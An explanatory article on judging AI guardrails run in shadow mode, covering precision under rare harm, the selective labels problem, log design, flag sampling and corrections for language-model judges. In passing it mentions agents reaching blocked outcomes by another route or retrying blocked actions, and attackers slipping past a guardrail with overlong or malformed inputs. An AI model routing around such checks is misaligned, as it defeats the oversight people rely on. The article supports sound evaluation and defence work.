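# Evaluating AI guardrails in shadow deployment without ground-truth outcomes

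## What a shadow test of a guardrail can and cannot show

A guardrail automatically allows or blocks a request to an AI system, the system's response, or an action that an AI agent is about to take. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a ceiling on refunds. Others are classifiers, often language models, that read an exchange and return a verdict or a score. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Uber that checks each message before it reaches a customer-facing agent and each answer before it reaches the customer.

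A badly tuned guardrail blocks legitimate work, so organisations often begin with shadow deployment, in which the guardrail runs on live traffic and logs its decisions, but its blocks don't take effect until enforcement begins. *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes AWS's version. AWS checks each request against both the policies in force and the policies on trial. Only the policies in force determine the answer the caller gets, while the trial policies' decisions are logged.

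This extra step is needed mainly because live traffic differs from test data. ezrules' *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork*, which describes the same method in a rule engine, gives the example of a field that arrives as text where the rule expected a number. Replaying old events would miss such a change if it came after they were stored. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a real case from an automated observer in a production agent system. On the first production run, a rule that looked for repeated boilerplate text misfired on a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources. Under enforcement, the error would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it the same day, before the rule could block anything. Administrators of the company-wide AI gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) likewise keep new controls in shadow until they understand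 the effect, because a rule that goes straight into force can start blocking at once.

Shadow deployment is good at exposing faults like these, which anyone can recognise. Deciding whether to enforce the guardrail requires more evidence, as some arithmetic shows.

### One month of agent actions

Suppose a company runs a new guardrail in shadow for a month, over 1,000,000 agent actions. The guardrail flags 2,000 of them as would-be blocks, meaning actions it would have stopped under enforcement. If 100 of the million actions were harmful and the guardrail flagged 80 of those, then it also flagged 1,920 harmless actions and missed 20 harmful ones.

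| Measure | Definition | Value in the example | Can the team read it off the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of all cases that the guardrail flags | 0.2% | Yes |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are harmful | 0.01% | No |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 4% | No |
| Recall | Share of harmful cases that the guardrail flags | 80% | No |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the guardrail flags | 0.19% | No |

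The miss rate is one minus recall, here 20%. The guardrail has a false positive rate of only 0.19%, but its precision is only 4% because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1. False positives therefore far outnumber correct detections, and 24 of every 25 actions the guardrail would block are harmless.

A guardrail's precision therefore depends on the traffic it screens. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of benign interactions pass. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack, and 8.3% when one in a thousand is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports similarly low precision in tests of a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, which means that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time.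 When attacks made up 2% of traffic and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

The team in the example has only the first two numbers, the million actions and the 2,000 flags. It lacks the ground truth, the correct label of each case. One equation connects the rest:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

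The log gives the left-hand side of the equation, a flag rate of 0.2%, but none of the three unknowns on the right. If all 100 harmful actions are among the flags, recall is 100% and precision is 5%. If none are, both are zero, and the log is the same. The number of harmful actions is also unknown. There might have been 4,000, of which the guardrail caught 2,000 with no false alarms. The counts of actions and flags are compatible with any recall from 0 to 100%.

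The flags from a shadow test put an upper limit on the false positive rate, since at most all of the flags are false. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested an Anthropic guardrail against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month of shadow deployment, its flag rate, which they defined as the proportion of queries refused, was 0.05%. Anthropic's public announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reported this as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries". That figure is sound as an upper limit so long as harmful queries are rare, but as an estimate it assumes that every flagged query was harmless. If half of them were real attempts to get weapons advice, the false positive rate would be about 0.025%, and the guardrail would refuse harmless queries half as often as the announcement suggests.

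### Two outcomes for every case

Every case has two potential outcomes, one if the guardrail allows the action and one if it blocks it, but only one of them occurs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the classifier that vets the actions of the company's coding agent, gives the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. If the command runs, the remote branches are deleted. If a guardrail blocks it, the agent might ask the user, delete only the local copies, or look for another command with the same effect.

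In a shadow test, all million cases that reach the guardrail go ahead, so the outcome under "block" never occurs. All 100 harmful actions do their damage, including the 80 that the guardrail flagged, but the test has no record of these outcomes. Somebody may notice a lost branch weeks later, for example, and never trace it to the agent.

Under enforcement, by contrast, the consequences of blocking the 2,000 flagged actions are visible, but nobody can observe what those actions would have done, although a reviewer can still read the proposed commands. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), whose standard example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous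 Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that, similarly, a lender sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes, and an employer sees the performance only of the people it hires.

Whether a disagreement between a guardrail and the decision actually made can be checked against outcomes depends on which was stricter. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing a model against the past decisions of human loan officers. Where the model was stricter than the officers, repayment records showed who had been right. Where it would have lent and they had refused, there was no loan and so no record. If no other control is in force, a shadow guardrail is always in the stricter position, because it can only object to actions that went ahead. The facts needed to judge its objections therefore exist, but they stop accumulating once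 enforcement begins. They are also harder to collect than in lending, because lenders routinely record defaults, whereas few organisations keep records of harmful agent actions.

### Four gaps in the evidence

Four problems make it hard to reach a sound decision from a shadow log: labels are missing, harm is rare, responses to a block are not observed, and the incumbent has already removed some cases. The incumbent is the guardrail or approval process in force while the new one runs in shadow.

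Without labels, evaluators often measure agreement with the incumbent guardrail, but two guardrails can share a mistake, and a disagreement may be the incumbent's error. Pal and colleagues use block rates and disagreements at Uber only to choose examples to investigate, not as error rates. Evaluators also count blocks. *POLAR* (2026) breaks down 1,745 blocked agent actions by reason and domain, which shows where that guardrail intervenes. Nobody had labelled the actions harmful or benign, however, and the paper acknowledges that the counts do not establish prevented harm. Human reviewers can label the 2,000 flagged actions in the example, at some expense, but this leaves the other 998,000 unlabelled.

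Those 998,000 contain 20 harmful actions, about one in 50,000. A team that drew 1,000 of them at random and judged each one perfectly would have a 98% chance of finding no harmful actions, so even bounding the number of misses requires a much larger or better-targeted sample. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions with which to measure its coding guardrail's miss rate. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The guardrail missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also excludes harms that no one noticed.

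For the same reason, a log with no flags is weak evidence that a guardrail works. After the repair to its boilerplate rule, the observer in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* ran for 26 days in shadow without raising a flag. This is good evidence that the false alarm was gone but no evidence about recall, because the log would be empty whether there were no harmful cases or the observer missed them all. The AWS guide treats a count of changed decisions that stays at zero as a sign that enforcement will not block current traffic. That inference is correct, but it would also hold for a guardrail that never flags anything.

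A shadow test also cannot show how an agent would respond to a block, and no amount of labelling can fill that gap. In D'Amour's lending example, the outcome of a refusal is known, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. But an agent carries on after a block. Anthropic's coding tool tells the agent to find a safer path after a refusal, and a person takes over only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. What the agent does next can be better or worse than the original action. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 14 tasks with and without a guardrail called AttriGuard. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the guardrail cut the rate of a chosen unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. But after a block, an agent sometimes recovered the result that the user had authorised and sometimes lost it. A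 block could also change whether a later sensitive action went through the usual check.

In the example, the 80 flagged harmful actions are an optimistic count of the harms that enforcement would prevent, because the agent may cause some of them another way. The number of blocks could also differ from the 2,000 flags. It could be lower if the first block in a run leads the agent to try something else that isn't flagged, or higher if the agent keeps retrying blocked actions. Enforcement also lets attackers probe the guardrail by observing its responses, which they can't do in shadow mode because the guardrail doesn't respond.

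Cases that the incumbent removes distort the log differently depending on where the new guardrail sits. If it sits behind the incumbent, it never receives them, and the traffic looks less harmful than it is. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how large this distortion can be. Under one set of test conditions, Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% but carried them out at a rate of only 41%, because outside controls stopped about half of the attempts. If the two guardrails run side by side, the new one does judge these cases, but the incumbent still blocks them, so the log has the selective labels problem again: it can't show what would have happened if they had been allowed. AWS reports how often a trial policy would have changed the decision, given the policies already active. This is the right count for a team that wants to add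 a second layer, but a team that plans to retire the incumbent needs to know how many of the cases it catches the new guardrail would let through.

### Better than before, or safe enough

People who ask whether a guardrail "works" may be asking whether switching it on would be better than leaving it off, or whether the system would be safe enough to run with it on. These questions need different evidence.

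Whether enforcing the guardrail would be an improvement depends only on the actions that enforcement would treat differently. If no guardrail is currently in force, the 998,000 unflagged actions, including the 20 misses, go ahead either way and don't affect the comparison, except through knock-on effects of the blocks. Enforcement would prevent 80 harms, if the blocks hold, and cause 1,920 needless interruptions. It is therefore worthwhile if preventing one harm is worth more than avoiding 24 needless interruptions, though this is harder to calculate when harms differ in size. A team can answer much of this question by reviewing flagged cases and finding out what agents do after a block. If the guardrail would replace an existing safeguard, the team also needs to count the cases that only the existing safeguard would have stopped.

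Safety depends mostly on the 20 misses, any blocked harms that come back by another route, and how severe these harms are. A team may tolerate twenty overwritten scratch files a month but not one wiped production database. Reviewing flagged cases, however thoroughly, can't show how many harms get through or how severe they are.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has evidence of both kinds. The incumbent was a prompt asking users to approve each action, which they did 97% of the time. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company planted one dangerous command among each tester's prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, while the guardrail blocked 89% of the same commands. The guardrail clearly did better than habitual clicking, but about one planted command in nine still got past it. Anthropic says the guardrail "does not eliminate risk" and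 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Conversely, where agents hardly ever attempt anything harmful, the system may already be safe enough, and a guardrail that interrupts 1,920 harmless actions a month would only make it worse.

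## Designing the shadow run and its log

A team can answer either question only from what the shadow run recorded, and it can't record more afterward. If the guardrail changes halfway through the month, or the log keeps verdicts but no content, the month's traffic may be of little use.

### Freezing the guardrail and matching its conditions

The team should first freeze the guardrail, which means its model, prompt, rules and the threshold at which a score becomes a block. If an engineer raises the threshold in the second week, the month's flag rate describes neither version. At Uber, Pal and colleagues copy each policy's lists of allowed and blocked requests into a snapshot that later edits don't affect. To change a policy, developers clone it and test the clone. Uber uses the same snapshot in shadow and in limited enforcement, so it enforces exactly what it tested. The rule engine in ezrules'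 *Shadow Deployment* clears a rule's shadow results whenever someone deploys a new version of the rule. This keeps each version's results separate, but a team that wants the old results has to export them first.

The guardrail should also get exactly the input and the time it would have under enforcement. If it runs after the fact, it might read the output of a command that would still be waiting for approval under enforcement, or take ten seconds to reach a verdict that has to arrive in a tenth of a second. The log would then overstate how well the guardrail would perform once enforced.

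These limits can affect more cases than the classifier's verdicts do. Uber aims for 90% of guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, so its system rejects prompts above a maximum length before they reach the model. These prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic. At that rate, 21,000 of the million actions in the running example would get no verdict, about ten times as many as the guardrail flags. Blocking those actions would make the length limit the cause of most interruptions, while allowing them would let an attacker bypass the guardrail with a long prompt.

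Load also affects latency. In Uber's tests on a single accelerator, the slowest 1% of calls took more than 77 milliseconds at five requests a second and more than 104 milliseconds at fifty. Uber runs its shadow policies on only a sample of traffic. A log collected this way may show fewer timeouts than full traffic would cause, so a company that samples should also test the guardrail separately at full load.

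Finally, the shadow verdicts must not influence the live system. An agent that could read a shadow guardrail's verdicts, or had to wait for them, might behave differently than it would without the guardrail. Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, ran a shadow controller that recommends how much context and tool use to give an agent. The software excludes the controller's recommendations from the inputs that determine the agent's real actions.

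### What to log

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Time, and identifiers for the action, session and user | Grouping actions; tracing a harm that comes to light weeks later |
| Guardrail version and threshold | Keeping results from different versions apart |
| Score and decision | Finding near misses; seeing what another threshold would flag |
| Incumbent's decision and version | Finding cases that only one of the two would stop |
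| What happened to the action | Separating actions that ran from those that failed or that a person refused |
| Latency, timeouts and errors | Counting cases that got no verdict |
| The content the guardrail read | Judging later whether the verdict was right |

Pal and colleagues record the decision, the agent, the policy version, the latency and the final outcome of every interaction, and whether the guardrail was checking a user's message or the agent's answer. They don't mention a score, but their classifier can provide one. It replies with a single token, allow or block, and the probability the model computes for "block" can serve as the score. A team that logs this score can see how many flags a higher threshold would have removed, without running the test for another month.

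The log should record the guardrail version that actually ran. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* reports a policy's saved and enforced revisions separately, because an administrator may save a change before it takes effect.

The log also has to pair the two guardrails' decisions case by case, because comparing totals can miss most of the disagreement. In an example from ezrules, a candidate rule holds 612 of 4,820 events for review, and the production rule holds 391 of the same 4,820. The rules disagree about 221 events if the candidate holds everything the production rule holds, but about 1,003 if they hold no events in common.

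When the two rules disagree, either one may be wrong, so even an exact count of disagreements isn't an error rate. Pal and colleagues therefore warn against treating agreement with the active policy as ground truth. They estimate error rates only from examples with known labels or from independently judged samples.

The log also needs a row for each case where the guardrail returns no verdict. ezrules suppresses errors in the shadow evaluation to protect the live system, so an event that lacks a field the rule needs may leave no shadow result. Its documentation suggests comparing the number of results with the number of events. Without that check, a guardrail that crashes on unusual inputs can appear to have evaluated every event, and attackers may send such inputs on purpose.

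An empty log may also mean that the logging doesn't work. Web security has long used a form of shadow deployment in which a site sends browsers a "report-only" list of permitted sources for scripts and other material, and the browser reports violations without blocking anything. According to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, a reference page for web developers, the setting has no effect unless the site also specifies where to send the reports. A site owner who forgets to do this will see no violations and may wrongly conclude that the list is safe to enforce.

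*Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes two faults of this kind, which the developers found when they prepared to switch their observer on. Their automated tests had been writing about three invented failures a day into the production history for roughly two months. The setting meant to start enforcement never reached the program, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode. A simple safeguard is to send a few known-bad test actions through the live path, labelled so that analysts can exclude them, and check that each one is flagged in the log.

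Privacy limits restrict content more than anything else in the log. Wang's log holds an approximate time, a broad task category, the recommendation and a few indicators, but no prompts or answers. Wang acknowledges that it can't be used to measure realised savings, because it doesn't record the tokens used. A guardrail log without content would be even less useful, because nobody could judge whether a block would have been right. Uber keeps raw text out of its routine metrics. When it retains content, it takes a sample, removes or redacts what it doesn't need, restricts access and sets a deletion date.

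A shadow test should retain the content of every flagged case and of a random sample of unflagged ones, drawn at a known rate as the traffic arrives. The deletion date must be after the review. Redaction needs care because a file path or an account number may be what made an action harmful.

### Only the first would-be block is a forecast

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a code repository, and the agent takes ten steps. In steps 1 to 3, it lists the branches and checks which are in use. At step 4, it deletes several branches on the remote server. The shadow guardrail flags the command, but it still runs. At step 7, the agent forces the deletion of a branch that the server had protected, and the guardrail flags that too. At step 10, the agent reports to the user.

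Up to step 4, the log matches what enforcement would have produced, because the guardrail allowed the first three steps. The first flag therefore marks a block that would have occurred. But steps 5 to 10 were recorded after the deletion went ahead. Under enforcement, the agent would have received a refusal at step 4 and might never have attempted the action flagged at step 7, so this session would have had one block and possibly a second. Similarly, if the guardrail missed a harmful action at step 8, the block at step 4 might have prevented that action anyway.

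Later flags in a session don't predict how many blocks there would be, but they still help a team judge the classifier, because each verdict is right or wrong about its own action. The number of sessions with at least one flag does predict how many sessions enforcement would interrupt, provided that users make the same requests. If every session in the running example had ten actions, the 2,000 flags could fall in as few as 200 sessions or as many as 2,000. Enforcement would then interrupt between 0.2% and 2% of sessions, and the team couldn't narrow that range without session identifiers in the log.

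A session is sometimes too small a unit of analysis. If a live guardrail had refused a user's task on Monday, the user may have worded Tuesday's request differently, so a shadow flag on Tuesday is a less reliable forecast of what the live guardrail would flag. Counting only each user's first flag avoids this problem but discards a lot of data. User identifiers also show how the flags are distributed across users. If one faulty automated job produced most of the 2,000 flags, they are weak evidence of how the guardrail would treat anyone else.

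Driver assistance has the same problem. In 2016 Tesla announced that its cars would silently compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did (reproduced in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*). The comparison is sound at the moment the software would have braked, but a second later a car that had braked would be in a different position, and the drivers behind it would have reacted. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), on test scenarios for automated driving, concludes that a reliable safety assessment has to "close the loop", for example by simulating how other road users respond.

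In an example from *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a safety operator took over from the driving software during a left turn and let an oncoming vehicle pass. The researchers then simulated the scene from the moment of the takeover, with the software still in control. The simulated car turned first and braked less than the operator had, but this result depends on the simulated oncoming vehicle, which slowed to let it through.

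A team could branch an agent session in the same way. It would copy the state at step 4 into an isolated environment, return a refusal and let the agent continue. It would have to simulate the user's replies. The team can observe responses to real blocks only after enforcement starts.

### Stored history and live traffic

Before a shadow run, a team can backtest the guardrail on stored cases. The main advantage over a live run is that outcomes have had time to arrive. When a merchant proposes a new fraud rule, the payments company Stripe finds the past payments that match it and shows how many led to disputes or fraud warnings, how many were refunded, how many failed or were blocked, and how many succeeded. Backtesting still has the selective labels problem. For rules that would let more payments through, Stripe warns that merchants can't know which of the blocked payments would have turned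 out to be fraudulent.

Agent histories usually have fewer recorded outcomes than payment histories do, and stored transcripts may lack files or settings that the guardrail would read live. A backtest is still a quick way to find major faults. ezrules recommends backtesting a change first and moving to shadow deployment once there is a candidate version.

A model that performs well on stored data may not perform well on new cases. Medical researchers check for this with "silent trials", in which a model makes predictions about current patients that clinicians don't see. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial from August to December 2020. At a preset threshold, the model flagged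 all 523 kidneys, though only 136 were obstructed.

The new patients were younger than those in the earlier data and differed in which side was affected, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85, and an updated version of the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

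A guardrail team could easily overlook a fault that halved recall but left the flag rate at 0.2%, though it would notice one that made the guardrail flag everything. Kwong and colleagues could measure accuracy because patients' charts later recorded who had surgery. Even with that advantage, these trials in medicine vary in method and are not yet standardised, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the field.

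### How long to run, and when to enforce

The run should cover the ordinary cycles of the business, such as weekends and month-end payments. According to ezrules, two quiet hours reveal less than a full business day. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent deployment, with 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. The researchers aggregated the results by month, which makes gradual changes easier to see.

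The length of the shadow run also depends on the rarest cases the team needs to count. After a week, the guardrail in the example would have flagged about 470 actions, of which about 19 would be harmful. Even with perfect labels, the margin of error on those 19 would be about ±45%, and the estimate of precision would be about as uncertain. A full month, with 80 harmful actions flagged, would reduce the margin to about ±22%. Both margins would be wider if the flags came in clusters. However, every month in shadow lets another 80 flagged harmful actions go ahead.

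The team should write down numerical criteria for enforcement before anyone reads the log, since the people who decide whether to enforce are often the people who built the guardrail. Tesla said its cars would start to brake on radar once the data showed that "false braking events would be rare" (Fortune, 2016), but that criterion doesn't specify an acceptable rate. Wang reports a live test of the resource controller in which a quality score fell from 0.899 to 0.894, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wang notes that this doesn't establish that quality held up, because the test had no predefined limit on an acceptable loss.

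*Mechanizing the User's Eye* gives the most explicit criteria for going live. Before reading the shadow data, the developers required that no systematic false alarm remain unfixed, that the observer have either one confirmed detection or a period without flags, and that its running cost stay low. The observer met all three criteria and went live. A detector that never flags anything would also have met them, so they test only whether enforcement would cause trouble. The developers had separate evidence that the observer could detect failures, from an offline test in which it caught all six known ones. They also relied on being able to reverse the decision with a single setting.

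The criteria for enforcing a guardrail that blocks actions should include evidence that it catches harm. Suppose the team in the example decides that preventing one harm is worth 50 needless interruptions. Enforcement is then worthwhile if more than one in 51 flagged actions (about 2%) is harmful, provided that blocking them prevents the harm. The team could commit to enforcing if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for precision is above 2% and the guardrail also stops at least 80% of a set of known-bad test actions. It could also require that the guardrail would have blocked an action in no more than 1% of sessions.

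The plan should also cover a run that produces too few flags to judge. The observer in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* raised no flags in 12 recorded days after it went live. The developers' rules required them to report its precision as undefined, although "no false positives" would also have been true.

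## Judging the would-be blocks

The guardrail flagged 2,000 actions during the shadow run, and the team plans to enforce it only if its precision is clearly above 2%. There will be no outcomes to show which flags were right, so people have to read a sample of the flagged actions and judge whether each flag was correct.

### Defining harm

Reviewers first need a written definition of harm, because their count of harmful actions depends on it. Suppose an agent tried to delete a database and failed because it lacked permission. The command did no damage, but a reviewer might still call the attempt harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled the outputs of language models under attack on a five-level scale from outright refusal to full compliance. The study counted partial compliance and above as harmful, so an output could count even if its instructions would have failed in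 practice. This definition suits a study of whether models refuse, but it would lead a company to overestimate prevented damage.

For agent actions, the definition also has to cover authorisation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. A refund, for example, is legitimate while the agent has a valid delegation and forbidden after someone revokes it. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart, so the review file also needs the user's request, the policy in force at the time and any approvals.

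Reviewers may know things that the guardrail couldn't. If a user spent the next day restoring deleted branches, the deletion was probably harmful, even if nothing in the session suggested it. Reviewers can therefore judge both whether the action was harmful and whether the guardrail had enough information to tell. The first judgment determines precision, and the second helps developers see which errors a better classifier could fix. Reviewers should also record how severe each harm was, and they need a "cannot tell" option so they don't have to guess.

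### Sampling the flags

Some would-be blocks are malfunctions, which the team should count separately. In tests by Jing and colleagues, a small model that had to explain its verdict in a set structure gave no usable verdict on 117 to 124 of 160 inputs, and the system blocked the operation each time. A simple count of blocks would mix these failures with real refusals. Forcing the output into a valid format made every verdict usable, though some were still wrong.

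Suppose all 2,000 flags in the example are real verdicts. The team draws 400 at random, and reviewers find 16 of them harmful. The estimated precision is 4%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which works well for small proportions, is about 2.5% to 6.4%, or roughly 50 to 128 harmful actions among the 2,000. The lower end is above 2%, so the guardrail meets the precision criterion the team set in advance. If the team had read only 100 flags and found four harmful, the estimate would still be 4%, but the interval would be 1.6% to 9.8% and the guardrail would fail.

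The sample has to be random because the easiest flags to find are unrepresentative. Reading the highest-scoring flags first, for instance, would probably overstate precision. If the flags are clustered in a few sessions, the team should calculate the interval by resampling whole sessions.

The interval also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes, which matter a great deal when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly marked 2% of the 384 harmless flags as harmful, they would add about eight cases to the 16 real ones, and precision would appear to be 6%.

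### Blind double review

Two people should review each flag without seeing each other's answers or the guardrail's score. The team should also mix in some unflagged actions so that reviewers can't assume the guardrail flagged everything in the queue. It will need these actions to estimate misses as well. At five minutes a review, reviewing 400 flags twice takes about 67 hours.

Jing and colleagues had three specialists in security and access control label cases independently, using a shared guideline and the same evidence the guardrails had. All three agreed on 186 of 200 cases. After they discussed the other 14, the majority label changed in three. In *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests AI tutoring systems, two annotators discuss their disagreements, and a senior researcher decides any that remain.

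*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by annotators misunderstanding what to label from those caused by a real ambiguity in the policy. Clearer instructions resolve the first kind, but the second requires a change to the policy. If the disputed flags in the example all involve, say, deleting files that the agent itself created, the team should decide whether the policy allows this and review the affected flags again.

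Agreement between two reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose the same action on 85.5% of 27,819 items. The 4,032 disagreements went to adjudication, along with 932 items on which both annotators agreed but a model's output differed. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of whether models detect mental health crises, had a psychologist re-examine the 131 of 600 cases in which the human label differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude models. Rechecking labels that differ from model outputs is an efficient way to find slips, but it misses mistakes that people and models share. It can also pull the labels toward the models, so a team that later evaluates the same models with those labels will overrate them.

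The usual measures of agreement can mislead when harm is rare. If two reviewers each marked 16 of the 400 flags as harmful, but never the same flag, they would still agree on 92% of the sample. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it would be slightly below zero. But kappa can also be low when reviewers do well. In *SameFact* (2026), annotators checking safety scenarios agreed on 92% to 99% of judgments, yet kappa was low or zero on several questions because nearly every answer was "pass", and in such data a single disagreement lowers kappa sharply.

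The raw counts are easier to interpret. Suppose both reviewers mark 12 flags as harmful and disagree on ten others, and the adjudicator judges four of those ten harmful. That gives the 16 in the example. Precision could have ranged from 3%, if the adjudicator had judged none of the ten harmful, to 5.5%, if the adjudicator had judged them all harmful. The team should report this range alongside the confidence interval.

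### Labels that already exist

Review is slow, so teams look for labels they already have. Each kind has its own bias.

**User approvals.** If the incumbent asks users to approve each action, every flagged action that ran has an approval. But many people approve out of habit, as Anthropic's test with planted commands showed. Evaluators who treat approval as proof that an action was harmless would count almost every flag as a false alarm. A refusal is stronger evidence, though people also refuse harmless actions because they have changed their minds or want the task done differently.

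Users don't complain about wrongful blocks during a shadow run, because the guardrail isn't blocking anything. Any complaints are about damage that users noticed and traced to the agent. Once the guardrail is enforced, users do complain about blocks, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the blocks are correct. Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet repeated false denials may disable the guardrail or grant the agent broader permissions.

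Incident reports are usually reliable but few and late. If they covered only eight of the 80 harmful flagged actions, a team relying on them would estimate precision at 0.4% instead of 4%. Reports are more useful for setting a lower limit on harm and for checking reviewers, who should have marked those eight actions as harmful.

Using the incumbent guardrail's decisions as labels tends to make the new guardrail's precision look too low, because a disagreement may be the incumbent's mistake. If developers trained the new guardrail on those decisions, the two guardrails are likely to share mistakes, and precision may look too high instead.

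### Correcting a language model's verdicts

A language model can judge all 2,000 flags far more cheaply than people can, but its raw count may be badly wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people read 6,642 outputs that one automated judge had marked as harmful and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges, tested on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, did only slightly better than chance on average. Most of these outputs came from attacks, some of which search for text that a judge will call harmful, so a judge may do better on ordinary traffic.

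The team can correct the count if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it marks as harmless. Suppose 80 of 2,000 flagged actions are harmful, and the judge's sensitivity on the flagged actions is 90% and its specificity is 95%. It marks 72 of the 80 harmful actions as harmful, but also 96 of the 1,920 harmless ones. The total is 168, or 8.4% of the flags, more than double the true 4%.

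Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected share = (share marked harmful + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.034 / 0.85, or 4%.

The corrected precision depends heavily on specificity because most flags are harmless. If the true specificity were 92%, the same 8.4% would correspond to a precision of about 0.5%, and at 91% the formula would give a negative number. With only 384 harmless flags, the team could measure specificity to within about two points. That uncertainty alone would leave the corrected precision anywhere between about 1.5% and 6.4%.

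Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty and work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than plain review with the same human effort. When harm is rare, the judge has to be extremely accurate. By their formula, if fewer than about 6% of cases are harmful, even a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity gives a less precise estimate than plain review, however many cases it labels. The judge in the example is slightly less accurate than that, and the precision is only 4%, so the team would get a better estimate by using its 400 human labels directly.

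The correction remains valid if the share of harmful cases changes, so long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A team could therefore measure the judge once and reuse the result in later months, but the error rates may change too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, using one set of error rates for both. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for the first model than for the second.

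A team comparing two guardrails, or two versions of one, could make the same mistake, because each produces its own mix of false alarms. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when either rate is low or differs between systems.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many model labels with a few human ones without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the judge's average on cases that nobody reviewed, then corrects it by the average difference between people and the judge on the cases that people did review:

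estimate = judge's share on unreviewed flags + (human share − judge's share on reviewed flags)

Suppose the judge marks as harmful 134 of the 1,600 unreviewed flags (8.4%) and 34 of the 400 reviewed ones (8.5%). Human reviewers found 16 of those 400 harmful (4%), so the judge overstates harm by 4.5 points in the reviewed sample. Subtracting that from 8.4% gives an estimate of 3.9%. If the reviewed flags are a random sample, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

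In this example, however, the plain version is less precise than ignoring the judge. A tuned version, often called PPI++, fixes this by giving the judge's labels a weight according to how well they track the human ones. Here the best weight is about a third. The formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these margins for 400 reviewed flags and 1,600 that only the judge has labelled:

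| Method | 95% margin of error around 4% |
|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.0 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±2.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 points |

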